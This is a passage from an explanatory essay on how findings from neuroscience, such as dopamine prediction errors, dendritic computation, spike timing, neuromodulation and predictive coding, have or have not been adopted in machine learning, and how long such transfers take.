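They compared the two theories in 11 tests, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. A TD error should be largest at first and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse, although they had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, they lengthened the delay between cue and reward from 3 to 9 seconds. TD learning discounts delayed rewards, so the response to the cue should have weakened, but it did not change significantly.

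Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine in this region does not carry a TD error. But they conceded that they could not exclude every version of the theory, because modellers can choose how the animal represents its situation, including the time between trials. Schultz and colleagues had been least sure of this part of the model in 1997.

In their reply, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of cue and reward. Unannounced extra rewards reduced both the dopamine response to the cue and the licking that followed it, but extra rewards with their own cue reduced neither. The retrospective theory has trouble explaining this difference, because in both cases a smaller share of rewards follows the original cue. A TD model can explain the first result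 if it assigns a value to the time between trials. Unannounced rewards raise that value, so the cue signals a smaller improvement when it arrives.

Other evidence is mixed. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that a causal-learning model fitted their data better than a standard reinforcement-learning model. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of mice for about an hour a day, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The 60-second group needed 94 trials on average to learn the cue and the 600-second group needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. A standard TD model does not predict this, because the modeller chooses how much the animal learns per trial. The modeller could make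 the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but would then have to justify that choice, whereas the retrospective theory already explains it.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025), Campbell, Ra and colleagues looked for the circuit that would compute the temporal-difference error. They used light to activate a type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens whose activity resembles a value signal. Dopamine neurons fired briefly when the activation began and fell below their normal rate when it stopped. Across seven patterns of stimulation, the response was close to the present input, slightly discounted, minus the recent input, which is the subtraction in Sutton's formula. The stimulation was artificial, but in a task with real water, temporarily silencing the same region increased the dopamine response to expected rewards and did not change the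 response to unexpected ones.

A few groups produced most of this evidence, which makes it harder to weigh. Namboodiri co-wrote all three papers that favour retrospective learning, and Naoshige Uchida of Harvard co-wrote the reply, the circuit study and the distributional paper. The circuit study is strong evidence that the brain computes something like a TD error, but the results on the spacing of rewards are equally strong evidence that the 1997 model does not fully explain how dopamine controls learning.

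### Several time scales and several signals

Some recent findings extend the TD theory. A predictor with a single discount factor can give the same value to a small, early reward and a larger, later one. If rewards lose half their value each second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 2 in two seconds are both worth 0.5. A second predictor that keeps 90 per cent per second values them at 0.9 and 1.62, so comparing the two predictors distinguishes the cases. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that prediction errors in rats have different time horizons in different parts of the striatum. In 2025 Paul Masset and colleagues, and separately Margarida Sousa and colleagues, reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates. William Fedus and colleagues had already trained machine learning agents with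 many discount factors in 2019.

Other dopamine signals seem to have little to do with the value of rewards. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events follow which. The rats learned the associations, but the cues did not gain the value that a simple TD account would require.

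Greenstreet, Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different error signal at the rear of the striatum in mice learning to respond to sounds. It reflects how far an action departs from what the animal usually does in that situation, and it strengthens repeated pairings of sound and action regardless of their value. An animal can't learn to seek reward from this signal alone, but the signal can stabilise what the animal has learned from the reward signal. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the work, suggests in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that this mechanism is responsible for habits.

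### Theory as a condition for recognising a finding

Neuroscientists took the TD-error theory from machine learning and tested it, so the influence ran in that direction even if dopamine turns out to signal something else. The theory also affected which experiments they ran. Seitz and colleagues (2022) complain that once researchers had interpreted the dopamine signal as a TD error, they studied it almost exclusively in tasks where a cue comes before a reward. Jeong and colleagues similarly argue that earlier experiments had used only conditions in which the TD theory and their alternative make similar predictions. A borrowed theory can therefore help researchers recognise some findings but delay others.

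The distributional case gives the clearest measure of the first effect. In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Schultz noted in a footnote that dopamine neurons seemed to differ in how they responded to the probability of reward. Later researchers also found that cells varied in their relative responses to good and bad surprises, but treated this as incidental, as measurement error, or as a problem for the theory. Dabney and colleagues describe some of the relevant data as "hiding in plain sight". The distributional explanation came 17 years after the footnote, but only three years after engineers published a practical algorithm in which such variation had a purpose.

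## Neuroscience findings that mainstream machine learning has not adopted

Unlike the findings discussed so far, some well-established facts about the brain have no close counterpart in successful machine-learning systems, although some have had determined advocates for decades. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers to discuss what AI could still take from neuroscience, and Zador and colleagues published the conclusions in 2026. They argue that AI learns inflexibly, wastes energy and copes badly with the physical world, and that brains avoid these problems through sparse spikes, feedback connections, constant prediction, and chemicals that control when and how much to learn. Their near-term goals include adding this chemical control, and the computing done by dendrites, to artificial networks.

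Some researchers who looked for an ingredient missing from artificial networks were disappointed. In Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), Anthony Zador recalled that he had spent his doctorate looking for things that biological networks had and artificial ones lacked. He chose dendritic computation, and concluded that it was not what was holding artificial networks back. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the same audience that his biggest mistake had been to believe in a "special sauce" of intelligence. The neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget agreed that neuroscience had influenced AI, but objected that the usual examples are 40 or 50 years old.

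The general arguments on both sides are weak, and the individual findings are more informative. A weakness in AI does not show that a particular feature of the brain would fix it, and Zador's early judgment was about the small networks of his student days.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A feature of the brain might be missing from leading systems for any of four reasons, which predict different experimental results.

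| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Biological constraint: cells need the feature because of how they grow or signal, and software does not | At equal size, networks with the feature do no better than networks without it |
| Hardware mismatch: the feature is useful but runs badly on present chips | It gives a gain per weight or per operation that disappears in running time on a graphics processor (GPU) and returns on other chips |
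| Poor understanding: nobody knows which version to copy | Models of the feature disagree, and the results depend on the choice of model |
| Substitute: networks already get the benefit another way | It helps a bare network but adds nothing to one that has the standard component |

A finding may go unadopted for more than one reason. Small experiments can also mislead. For example, convolutional networks looked like a specialized tool until large collections of photographs existed. But few features of the brain are tested in large experiments. According to Chance and colleagues, AI researchers can lose interest in a brain-inspired idea if it does not improve results on an accepted benchmark fairly quickly.

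### Computation in dendrites

A unit in an artificial neural network adds up all its inputs in one step. In a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, neighbouring synapses on the same dendrite can reinforce one another and set off a local spike before their signals reach the cell body. This interaction depends largely on NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited.

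According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel argued in 2003 that predicting the firing of one pyramidal neuron requires an artificial network of at least two layers, with hidden units for the dendrites and an output unit for the cell body. Later experiments found dendrites whose spikes are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and smaller when it is stronger. Such a dendrite could compute XOR, which a single threshold unit cannot.

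Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of a neuron by training networks to imitate it. The networks had to predict the spikes of a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell to the millisecond. One hidden unit was enough to imitate a simple textbook neuron, but the pyramidal cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. In the 2021 journal version, the pyramidal cell needed five to eight layers, and one hidden layer was enough once the NMDA receptors were removed from the simulation.

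The network that imitated the neuron needed to be deep partly because it had no memory and worked from a window of past inputs, a qualification often lost when people cite this result to equate a neuron with a deep network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with internal memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same simulation with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, and a version with simplified branches needed about 8,000, compared with roughly 10 million for the earlier network.

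In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) built networks in which each dendrite receives input from part of an image and connects to a single cell body. On several small image collections, these networks matched the best ordinary networks, which were fully connected rather than convolutional, with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. The savings largely disappeared when every dendrite received input from the whole image, and randomly connected sparse networks came closer to the dendritic ones when their inputs were restricted in the same way. Much of the gain therefore came from sparse, local wiring, and convolutional networks have had local wiring since the 1980s.

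Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, with Poirazi among them, asked directly why artificial networks have no dendrites. Each of their neurons has $K$ dendrites, which all see the same inputs $x$ but have their own weights:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as rectification. Adding dendrites adds weights, so a fair comparison gives the dendritic layer fewer neurons. For example, a layer of 8 ordinary units with 8 inputs has 64 weights, as does a layer of 4 neurons with 4 inputs and 4 dendrites each (4 × 4 × 4).

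On ImageNet, networks of equal size performed about equally well with or without dendrites, as long as the dendritic network had at least a quarter as many neurons per layer as the other. This remained true after Wu and colleagues removed 85 per cent of the weights. The dendritic networks needed less communication, because fewer neurons send fewer numbers from layer to layer. This matters for energy use because fetching numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

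Dendritic networks did better in other experiments. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a network with active dendrites and sparse activity learned several tasks at once far better than an ordinary network with 500,000 more parameters. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) compares architectures on a regression task that they must infer from examples in their input. The transformer was nearly perfect with 25 dimensions but no better than chance with 40, even after five times the usual training. The dendritic network still accounted for more than half of the variation with 50. Neither result shows what dendrites would add to a large language model.

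Hardware mismatch only partly explains why mainstream machine learning has not adopted more complex neurons. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) divided a fixed number of parameters between more neurons and more complex ones. The best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. When the parameter budget for a layer quadrupled, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25. They found a similar optimum when they fixed the running time instead, although they warn that GPUs suit some of their designs better than others. For biologically realistic dendrites, however, *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* describes the computation they require as a severe limit.

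As of 2026, dendritic networks remain experimental. The ImageNet results are evidence against any large gain in capacity, and ordinary layers seem to be an adequate substitute. Dendritic networks do reduce communication, but the benefit depends on chips and software that exploit it.

### Spikes and spike timing

Adrian's work on the all-or-none impulse dates from 1914, but the learning rule that depends on spike timing is much younger. In 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of rat cortex. A connection grew stronger if the sending cell fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fired 10 milliseconds after. Modellers usually describe this spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) with two exponential curves:

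$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A\, e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time from the sending cell's spike to the receiving cell's. If $A$ is 0.01 and $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, the weight increases by about 0.006 when the sending cell fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and by about 0.001 when it fires 40 milliseconds before. The weight decreases by about 0.006 when the sending cell fires 10 milliseconds after the receiving cell. A network that used this rule would exchange brief pulses instead of numbers and would learn without any error signal from higher layers.

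In 2015, Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook built a well-known spiking network that learned to recognise handwritten digits by spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). With 6,400 excitatory neurons, it classified 95 per cent of the test images correctly. It made about 500 errors in 10,000, whereas an ordinary network trained with dropout had already made only about 110. The comparison is slightly unfair because the spiking network used labels only after training, to assign its neurons to digits. Still, there is no known way for STDP to adjust a connection deep in a network according to its effect on an error at the output.

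Most builders of spiking networks therefore use backpropagation, substituting the slope of a smooth curve for the spike's missing slope during the backward pass. Others convert trained networks into spiking ones. *SpikingBrain* (2025) converted existing language models into spiking models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The smaller model begins its reply to an input of 4 million tokens more than 100 times sooner than a conventional model. The spikes probably contribute little to this speedup, because the model also replaces standard attention, which needs computation proportional to the square of the input's length, with a version that needs computation proportional to the length. The spiking code leaves about 69 per cent of the signals at zero. The model runs on GPUs, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes the earlier model's more than fortyfold energy saving as theoretical.

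The main argument for using spikes is that they save energy. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours and that the brain runs on about 20 watts. At 20 watts, a brain uses 4.4 megawatt-hours in 25 years, about 11,000 times less than the training. But once trained, one model can serve millions of people. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared the energy that people and language models use per word. A person who speaks 200 words a minute on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word, and language models on current GPUs use less.

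The GPUs manage this by batching, loading each weight from memory once and using it for many people's requests. A brain is efficient with a single conversation, and its synapses hold at least 200 times as much information as the largest of the 170 AI chips that Olin-Ammentorp surveyed. Spikes should therefore have their best chance in devices that serve one user and can't wait for a batch, such as robots. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's organization, are meant for such work. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, computes only when a spike arrives.

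Spikes seem to reflect a biological constraint, because an axon needs a pulse that does not fade over several centimetres, whereas a wire on a chip can carry a whole number. Hardware mismatch is a more plausible explanation for sparse activity than for spikes. Confirming it would require running a large spiking model on a neuromorphic chip and showing that it uses fewer resources than the best GPU system at equal accuracy. For STDP, poor understanding fits best, since the timing curve is well measured but its role in learning a difficult task is not.

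### Neuromodulators that gate learning

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, are chemicals that spread widely through the brain and change how neurons respond and learn. Normally, when a kitten has one eye closed, cells in its visual cortex soon come to respond mainly to the open eye. In 1986 Mark Bear and Wolf Singer found that destroying the supply of both noradrenaline and acetylcholine weakened this change, while destroying the supply of either one alone did not.

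In a network, the simplest version multiplies Hebb's rule by a third factor:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, M\, x\, y$$

The signal $M$ might be high when something is new or important and near zero otherwise, so the same activity can leave a lasting trace or none. $M$ covers arousal, novelty and attention as well as reward-prediction error.

In 2020, Shawn Beaulieu and colleagues trained one network to switch the units of another on and off according to the input. Switching a unit off also protects its weights from change, since a unit that is off passes back no error. The system then learned 600 kinds of handwritten character one after another, across 9,000 weight updates, while retaining most of what it had learned earlier.

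Going further has been hard because nobody knows exactly what to copy. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the neurobiologist Mac Shine says one would have no idea where to put neuromodulators in a neural network. The article also describes mice in which molecules from different branches of the same neuron affected whether the animal ran or stopped, so a single global number $M$ is probably too crude. Zador and colleagues, who want AI to adopt neuromodulation, concede that scientists are only beginning to understand how the signals interact.

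Machine learning has partial substitutes for gating, which adjusts learning according to whether an event matters. Developers lower the learning rate on a schedule during training, and common optimizers give each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients, but neither method takes an event's importance into account. There is little demand for a better method until models learn continually, because a deployed model with fixed weights has no learning to gate. Comparing gating with replay in a language model, using the same computing budget, would show whether gating adds anything. For now, the most convincing explanation for why gating has not been adopted is that it is poorly understood.

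### Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells

In the 1930s the physiologist Henry Dale suggested that a neuron releases the same transmitter at all its endings. John Eccles and colleagues named this Dale's principle in 1954, when they found that motor neurons inhibit one another only through a separate inhibitory cell. Modellers now use the name for a slightly different rule, that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. This rule has exceptions but holds for most of the cortex.

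For a network, this means that all the weights leaving a unit must have the same sign. The rule only forbids some weight settings, so it cannot expand the set of functions that a network of a given size can compute. Replacing an ordinary unit that has both positive and negative outgoing weights would take two units, one for each sign. Any benefit must come from easier learning or more robust solutions.

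Simply forcing all of a unit's outgoing weights to have the same sign, as Dale's principle requires, tends to make learning worse. In 2021 Jonathan Cornford and colleagues avoided this with inhibitory units that subtract from and divide a layer's activity, much as layer normalization does, and their networks learned as well as standard ones. Equal performance is a good result for a model of the brain, but it gives engineers no reason to switch.

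Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, tested whether the way inhibition acts makes a difference. They gave simulated dendrites separate excitatory input $E$ and inhibitory input $I$. At the tip of a dendrite, their two rules are

$$u_{\text{add}} = E - I, \qquad u_{\text{shunt}} = \frac{E}{1 + E + I}$$

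The division imitates shunting, in which an inhibitory synapse opens channels that let the excitatory current leak away. If $E$ is 2 and $I$ is 1, subtraction gives 1 and shunting gives 0.5. Doubling both inputs raises the subtraction result to 2 but the shunting result only to 0.57.

On small colour photographs, with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory contacts in each compartment, the two rules differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Subtraction did better with most other mixtures. Shunting helped when the images were noisy, but subtraction worked better under large changes in brightness, which is unexpected given the arithmetic above. Inhibition improved accuracy under both rules when the total number of contacts stayed the same. However, an ordinary network's negative weights already provide inhibition, so it doesn't need separate inhibitory cells.

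Dale's principle is the clearest case of a biological constraint. A neuron that makes one main transmitter either excites or inhibits other cells, so the opposite effect has to come from a different neuron. Artificial networks don't need this division because the same unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights.

### Feedback connections and predictive coding

In 1979 Kathleen Rockland and Deepak Pandya described how areas of the monkey's visual cortex are connected in both directions, with a different pattern of connections in each direction. Zador and colleagues say that the connections from higher areas to lower ones are at least as numerous as those from lower to higher. Predictive coding is a theory of what these descending connections do. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher areas send down predictions, and lower areas send up only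 the errors in those predictions.

A related method can train a network with a given input and desired output. Take the chain used earlier to explain backpropagation, with an input of 2, weights of 0.5 and 3, and a desired output of 5. The input predicts a hidden value of 1, but the hidden value $h$ is now free to move. It settles where the sum of the squared errors is smallest:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 3h)^2$$

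The minimum is at $h = 1.6$, which leaves an error of 0.6 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Each weight then changes by the step size times the error at its upper end times the activity at its lower end. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises by 0.01 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.012 and the second by 0.01 × 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.0032. Backpropagation also raised both weights, but by larger amounts, 0.12 and 0.02.

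Each weight change uses only information at the two ends of the connection, which makes the method more plausible in a brain. But while $h$ settles, the output error still reaches it through the weight of 3, so the simplest form of the method needs the same matched return path that makes backpropagation implausible. Settling also takes many small steps per example, while backpropagation needs one backward pass.

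In 2024 Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding matched backpropagation in small convolutional networks but fell behind in deeper ones. The following year Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. That removed one obstacle, but no leading system uses predictive coding as of 2026. Other proposals for local learning put the error signal in the dendrites. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) divides these into models whose dendrites represent errors explicitly and models in which errors only drive the activity implicitly. The variety of proposals shows that neuroscientists have not yet agreed on a mechanism for machine learning to copy.

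Even so, the best explanation for engineers' lack of interest in predictive coding is that they already have a substitute in backpropagation. It calculates exact derivatives, and a computer can easily use the same weights in both directions. Language models also learn by prediction, without sending predictions down through their layers. This assessment would change if predictive coding learned something important from fewer examples than backpropagation at the same scale, or if it trained faster on a chip whose units all settle at the same time.

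### Why unused findings matter to an average lag

| Finding | Finding date | Years without wide adoption by 2026 | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells | 1954 | 72 | Biological constraint |
| Feedback between cortical areas | 1979 | 47 | Substitute |
| Neuromodulators gate learning | 1986 | 40 | Poor understanding |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 1997 | 29 | Poor understanding |
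| Dendrites as a layer of computation | 2003 | 23 | Substitute |

Some of these dates are debatable, as in the earlier cases. The threshold unit, the visual hierarchy and rectification took 98, 50 and 86 years to reach wide adoption, an average of 78. That average covers only findings that were adopted, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a finding is to be adopted at all. Adding the five unused findings at their present ages would lower the average to about 56 years, but that figure would be misleading because their lags, if they are ever adopted, will be longer than their present ages.

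The explanations also affect which findings should count as awaiting adoption. If Dale's principle only reflects what a cell can manufacture, there is no reason to expect machine learning to adopt it, and the same is true of any feature that has a good enough substitute. Neuromodulation and spike timing may still be adopted. The three adoptions among the eight findings don't give a success rate, because the five findings in this section were chosen for having advocates. Chance and colleagues point out that the discovery of a new type of inhibitory cell, for example, is of little use to AI until someone describes what the cell does for the circuit. Neuroscientists publish many such discoveries, and hardly anyone tries to build a network with them.

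## Whether the lag has been shrinking

An average lag over a century of cases would be a poor predictor of the lag for the next finding if transfers have been speeding up. The table lists the cases by finding date, with lags from that date in brackets. A plus sign means the lag is still growing, and a dash marks a date too uncertain to count. The table omits backpropagation and adjustable connections because neither started from a published finding about the brain.

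| Finding and its counterpart | Finding date | Model | First working use | Wide adoption | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none impulse, threshold unit | 1914 | 1943 (29) | about 1960 (46) | 2012 (98) | Strong |
| Firing rates, rectification | 1926 | 1941 (15) | 2009 (83) | 2012 (86) | Mixed, mostly convergence |
| Unreliable synapses, dropout | 1954 | 1990 (36) | 2012 (58) | soon after 2012 (about 60) | Resemblance |
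| Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells | 1954 | – | – | None (72+) | – |
| Complex cells, convolutional networks | 1962 | 1980 (18) | 1989 (27) | 2012 (50) | Strong for the model, weaker after it |
| Feedback between cortical areas | 1979 | 1999 (20) | – | None (47+) | – |
| Divisive normalization | 1982 | 1992 (10) | 2008 (26) | None that lasted (44+) | Strong |
| Shifts of visual attention, transformers | – | 1985 | 2014 (29 from the model) | after 2017 | Mostly resemblance |
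| Neuromodulators gate learning | 1986 | – | – | None (40+) | – |
| Place-cell replay, experience replay | 1989 | 1995 (6) | 2013 (24) | about 2015 (26) | None for the algorithm |
| Dopamine, temporal-difference learning | 1990 | 1996 (6) | Algorithm came first, in 1988 | – | Reverse flow |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 1997 | – | – | None (29+) | – |
| Varied dopamine cells, distributional learning | 2003 | 2020 (17) | Algorithm came first, in 2017 | – | Reverse flow |
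| Dendrites as a layer of computation | 2003 | 2003 (0) | – | None (23+) | – |
| Theory of replay by gain and need | 2018 | 2018 (0) | 2021 (3) | None (8+) | Strong |

If we exclude cases that rest on resemblance or have no documented link, the lag to wide adoption falls from 98 years to 86 and then to 50. All three lags end with AlexNet in 2012, so the later findings necessarily have shorter lags. The decline therefore doesn't show that transfers have become faster.

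The lags to a first model don't share an end point, and they are more suggestive of a decline. For the four oldest cases with some documented influence, they are 29, 15, 18 and 10 years. The 18-year lag drops to 7 if Fukushima's hand-designed network of 1969 counts as the first model of the visual hierarchy, which makes the order less neat.

### Three recent transfers that look fast

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation, a remedy for catastrophic forgetting inspired by studies of mice published between 2009 and 2015. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry excitatory synapses, grow larger. The 2009 study found that these enlarged spines survive while the mouse learns other things. In two 2015 studies, researchers selectively erased the enlarged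 spines, and the mice lost the skill.

The method imitates this by making important weights hard to move. After a network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimizing

$$E_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

where $E_B$ is the error on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after task A, $F_i$ measures how much that weight matters to task A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of protection. The penalty works like a spring, with a stiffness that differs from weight to weight. Suppose task A left two weights at 1, and task B on its own would pull both to 3, with an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$ for each. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight of importance 9 settles at 1.2 and a weight of importance 0.25 settles at 2.6.

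Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, creating each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, while varying the penalty across weights allowed the network to do both. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, one game after another, capping the score for each game at 1, the human level. The total score stayed below 1 without the penalty, while agents trained with it learned several games. These agents also had a module for recognizing which game was being played, some game-specific parameters, and a replay memory for each game.

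The evidence of influence is good, since Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite the mouse studies in their introduction and call their algorithm analogous to what synapses do. But an engineer couldn't learn how to compute $F_i$ from the mouse experiments. The method came from Bayes' rule and a statistical approximation that David MacKay had used for neural networks in 1992. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes that there are several other ways to define a synapse's importance. The lag is seven years from the 2009 study, or one year from the 2015 ones.

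The method was not widely adopted. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls it promising but its broader applicability unresolved. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that it reduces forgetting, but found that it slightly impaired learning on new tasks. Language-model developers mostly chose replay, even though Kirkpatrick and colleagues had rejected it as impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would grow with each one.

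The lag was shorter still for a finding about the fruit fly's sense of smell. A fly's smell receptors feed about 50 channels, which connect to some 2,000 Kenyon cells. In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues reported that each Kenyon cell samples a handful of these channels, apparently at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5 per cent or so, leaving about 100 active cells as a tag for the smell. Four years later Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha recognised this process as a variant of locality-sensitive hashing, a technique from the 1990s that gives similar items similar tags so that a program can find near matches without comparing everything. The usual version compresses the data, whereas the fly expands them and keeps only the strongest responses. On collections of images and word vectors, the fly's version found near matches more accurately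 than the usual version with tags of the same length.

Several research groups extended the fly algorithm, but the large search systems that now serve language models mostly use other methods, such as graphs that link each item to its neighbours. The case also supports Gershman's point about theory. Dasgupta and his co-authors could see an algorithm in the fly's wiring because computer scientists had already invented a similar one.

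The lag was longer for grid cells, at 13 years. In 2005 Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and their colleagues described cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire at points forming a triangular grid across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to keep track of its position from its speed and turns, and about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. An agent that used the network was better than agents without it at finding goals in simulated mazes and taking shortcuts when doors opened.

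The lag is 13 years, but it is less clear what machine learning adopted. Nobody built the grids into the network, although its training targets were simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which did come from neuroscience. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete showed that such grids appear only under particular choices of target. The 2018 result has had more effect on the debate over what grid cells are for than on engineering, where robots and cars navigate by other methods.

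### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-publicized recent claim of a transfer came in June 2025, when Wang, Li and colleagues presented a network with two modules that run at different speeds. Their paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, credited the design to the brain. It cites a 2014 study by John Murray and colleagues, which reported that higher areas of the primate cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones. Measured from that study, the lag would be 11 years.

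In their model, a fast module updates its state at every step while the slow module's state stays fixed. After $T$ steps, the slow module updates once from the result, and the fast module starts again with the slow module's new state as context. After $N$ such cycles, the network computes its answer from the slow module's state. If $N$ and $T$ are both 2, the fast module updates four times and the slow module twice. An outer loop repeats this procedure to refine the answer until a learned signal stops it.

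The model was tiny by the standards of language models, with 27 million parameters, and had no pre-training. It scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a strong reasoning model at the time, scored 34.5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also compared the trained model with the mouse cortex using the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which activity spreads. It was about 90 in the model's slow module and 30 in its fast one, a ratio of 3. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. In an untrained copy of the network, the two modules had nearly equal values, so the difference came from training. They conceded that this correlational evidence doesn't show that the hierarchy causes the performance.

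ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, tested that directly. On hidden puzzles the model scored 32 per cent, which the testers called impressive for its size, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the testers then changed one part at a time, using the public puzzles:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 percentage points |
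| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Doubled |
| Training only on the examples that come with the 400 test puzzles | 31 per cent instead of 41 |
| 300 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

The two modules also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of their small advantage. Most of the performance came from the outer loop and from training on examples of the same puzzles that were in the test.

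The outer loop may have come from earlier machine learning work rather than from neuroscience. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer already had a refinement loop and a learned stopping rule in 2018. Wang and colleagues, however, link the outer loop's training scheme to brain rhythms that regulate learning, and its stopping signal to the difference between quick and deliberate thought.

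Further experiments mostly support the same conclusion about the modules. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) removed the slow module, enlarged the fast one, and got similar performance. *Less is More* (2025) describes Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which uses a single small network and, according to the paper, needs no biological argument to justify it. The model has 7 million parameters and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

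The distinction between fast and slow states may still matter for some puzzles. On very hard Sudokus, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4 per cent, against 55.0 for the original Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but merging its two states into one cut that to 71.9. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) recovered the loss with a single state whose channels change at different speeds, reading the answer only from the slower half. It beat the two-state version by 3.8 points with the same size and computation. They think the slow channels help by preventing overfitting, which is very different from abstract planning in the higher cortex. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that even the original model's division of labour depends on the task, with the developing solution held in the slow module for Sudoku and in the fast one for mazes.

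Machine learning also had networks with parts running at different speeds by 2014, when Murray's study appeared and Jan Koutník and colleagues introduced the Clockwork RNN. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is therefore poor evidence that the idea took 11 years to move from neuroscience to machine learning. Its biological motivation appears to have been sincere, but the part of the model it inspired contributed little to the headline score.

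### Right-censoring

The four recent lags, including the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's, are 7, 4, 13 and 11 years, an average of about 9. The three older findings with strong evidence of influence took 46, 27 and 26 years to reach a first working use, an average of 33. Comparing these averages could make transfer seem almost four times as fast as before.

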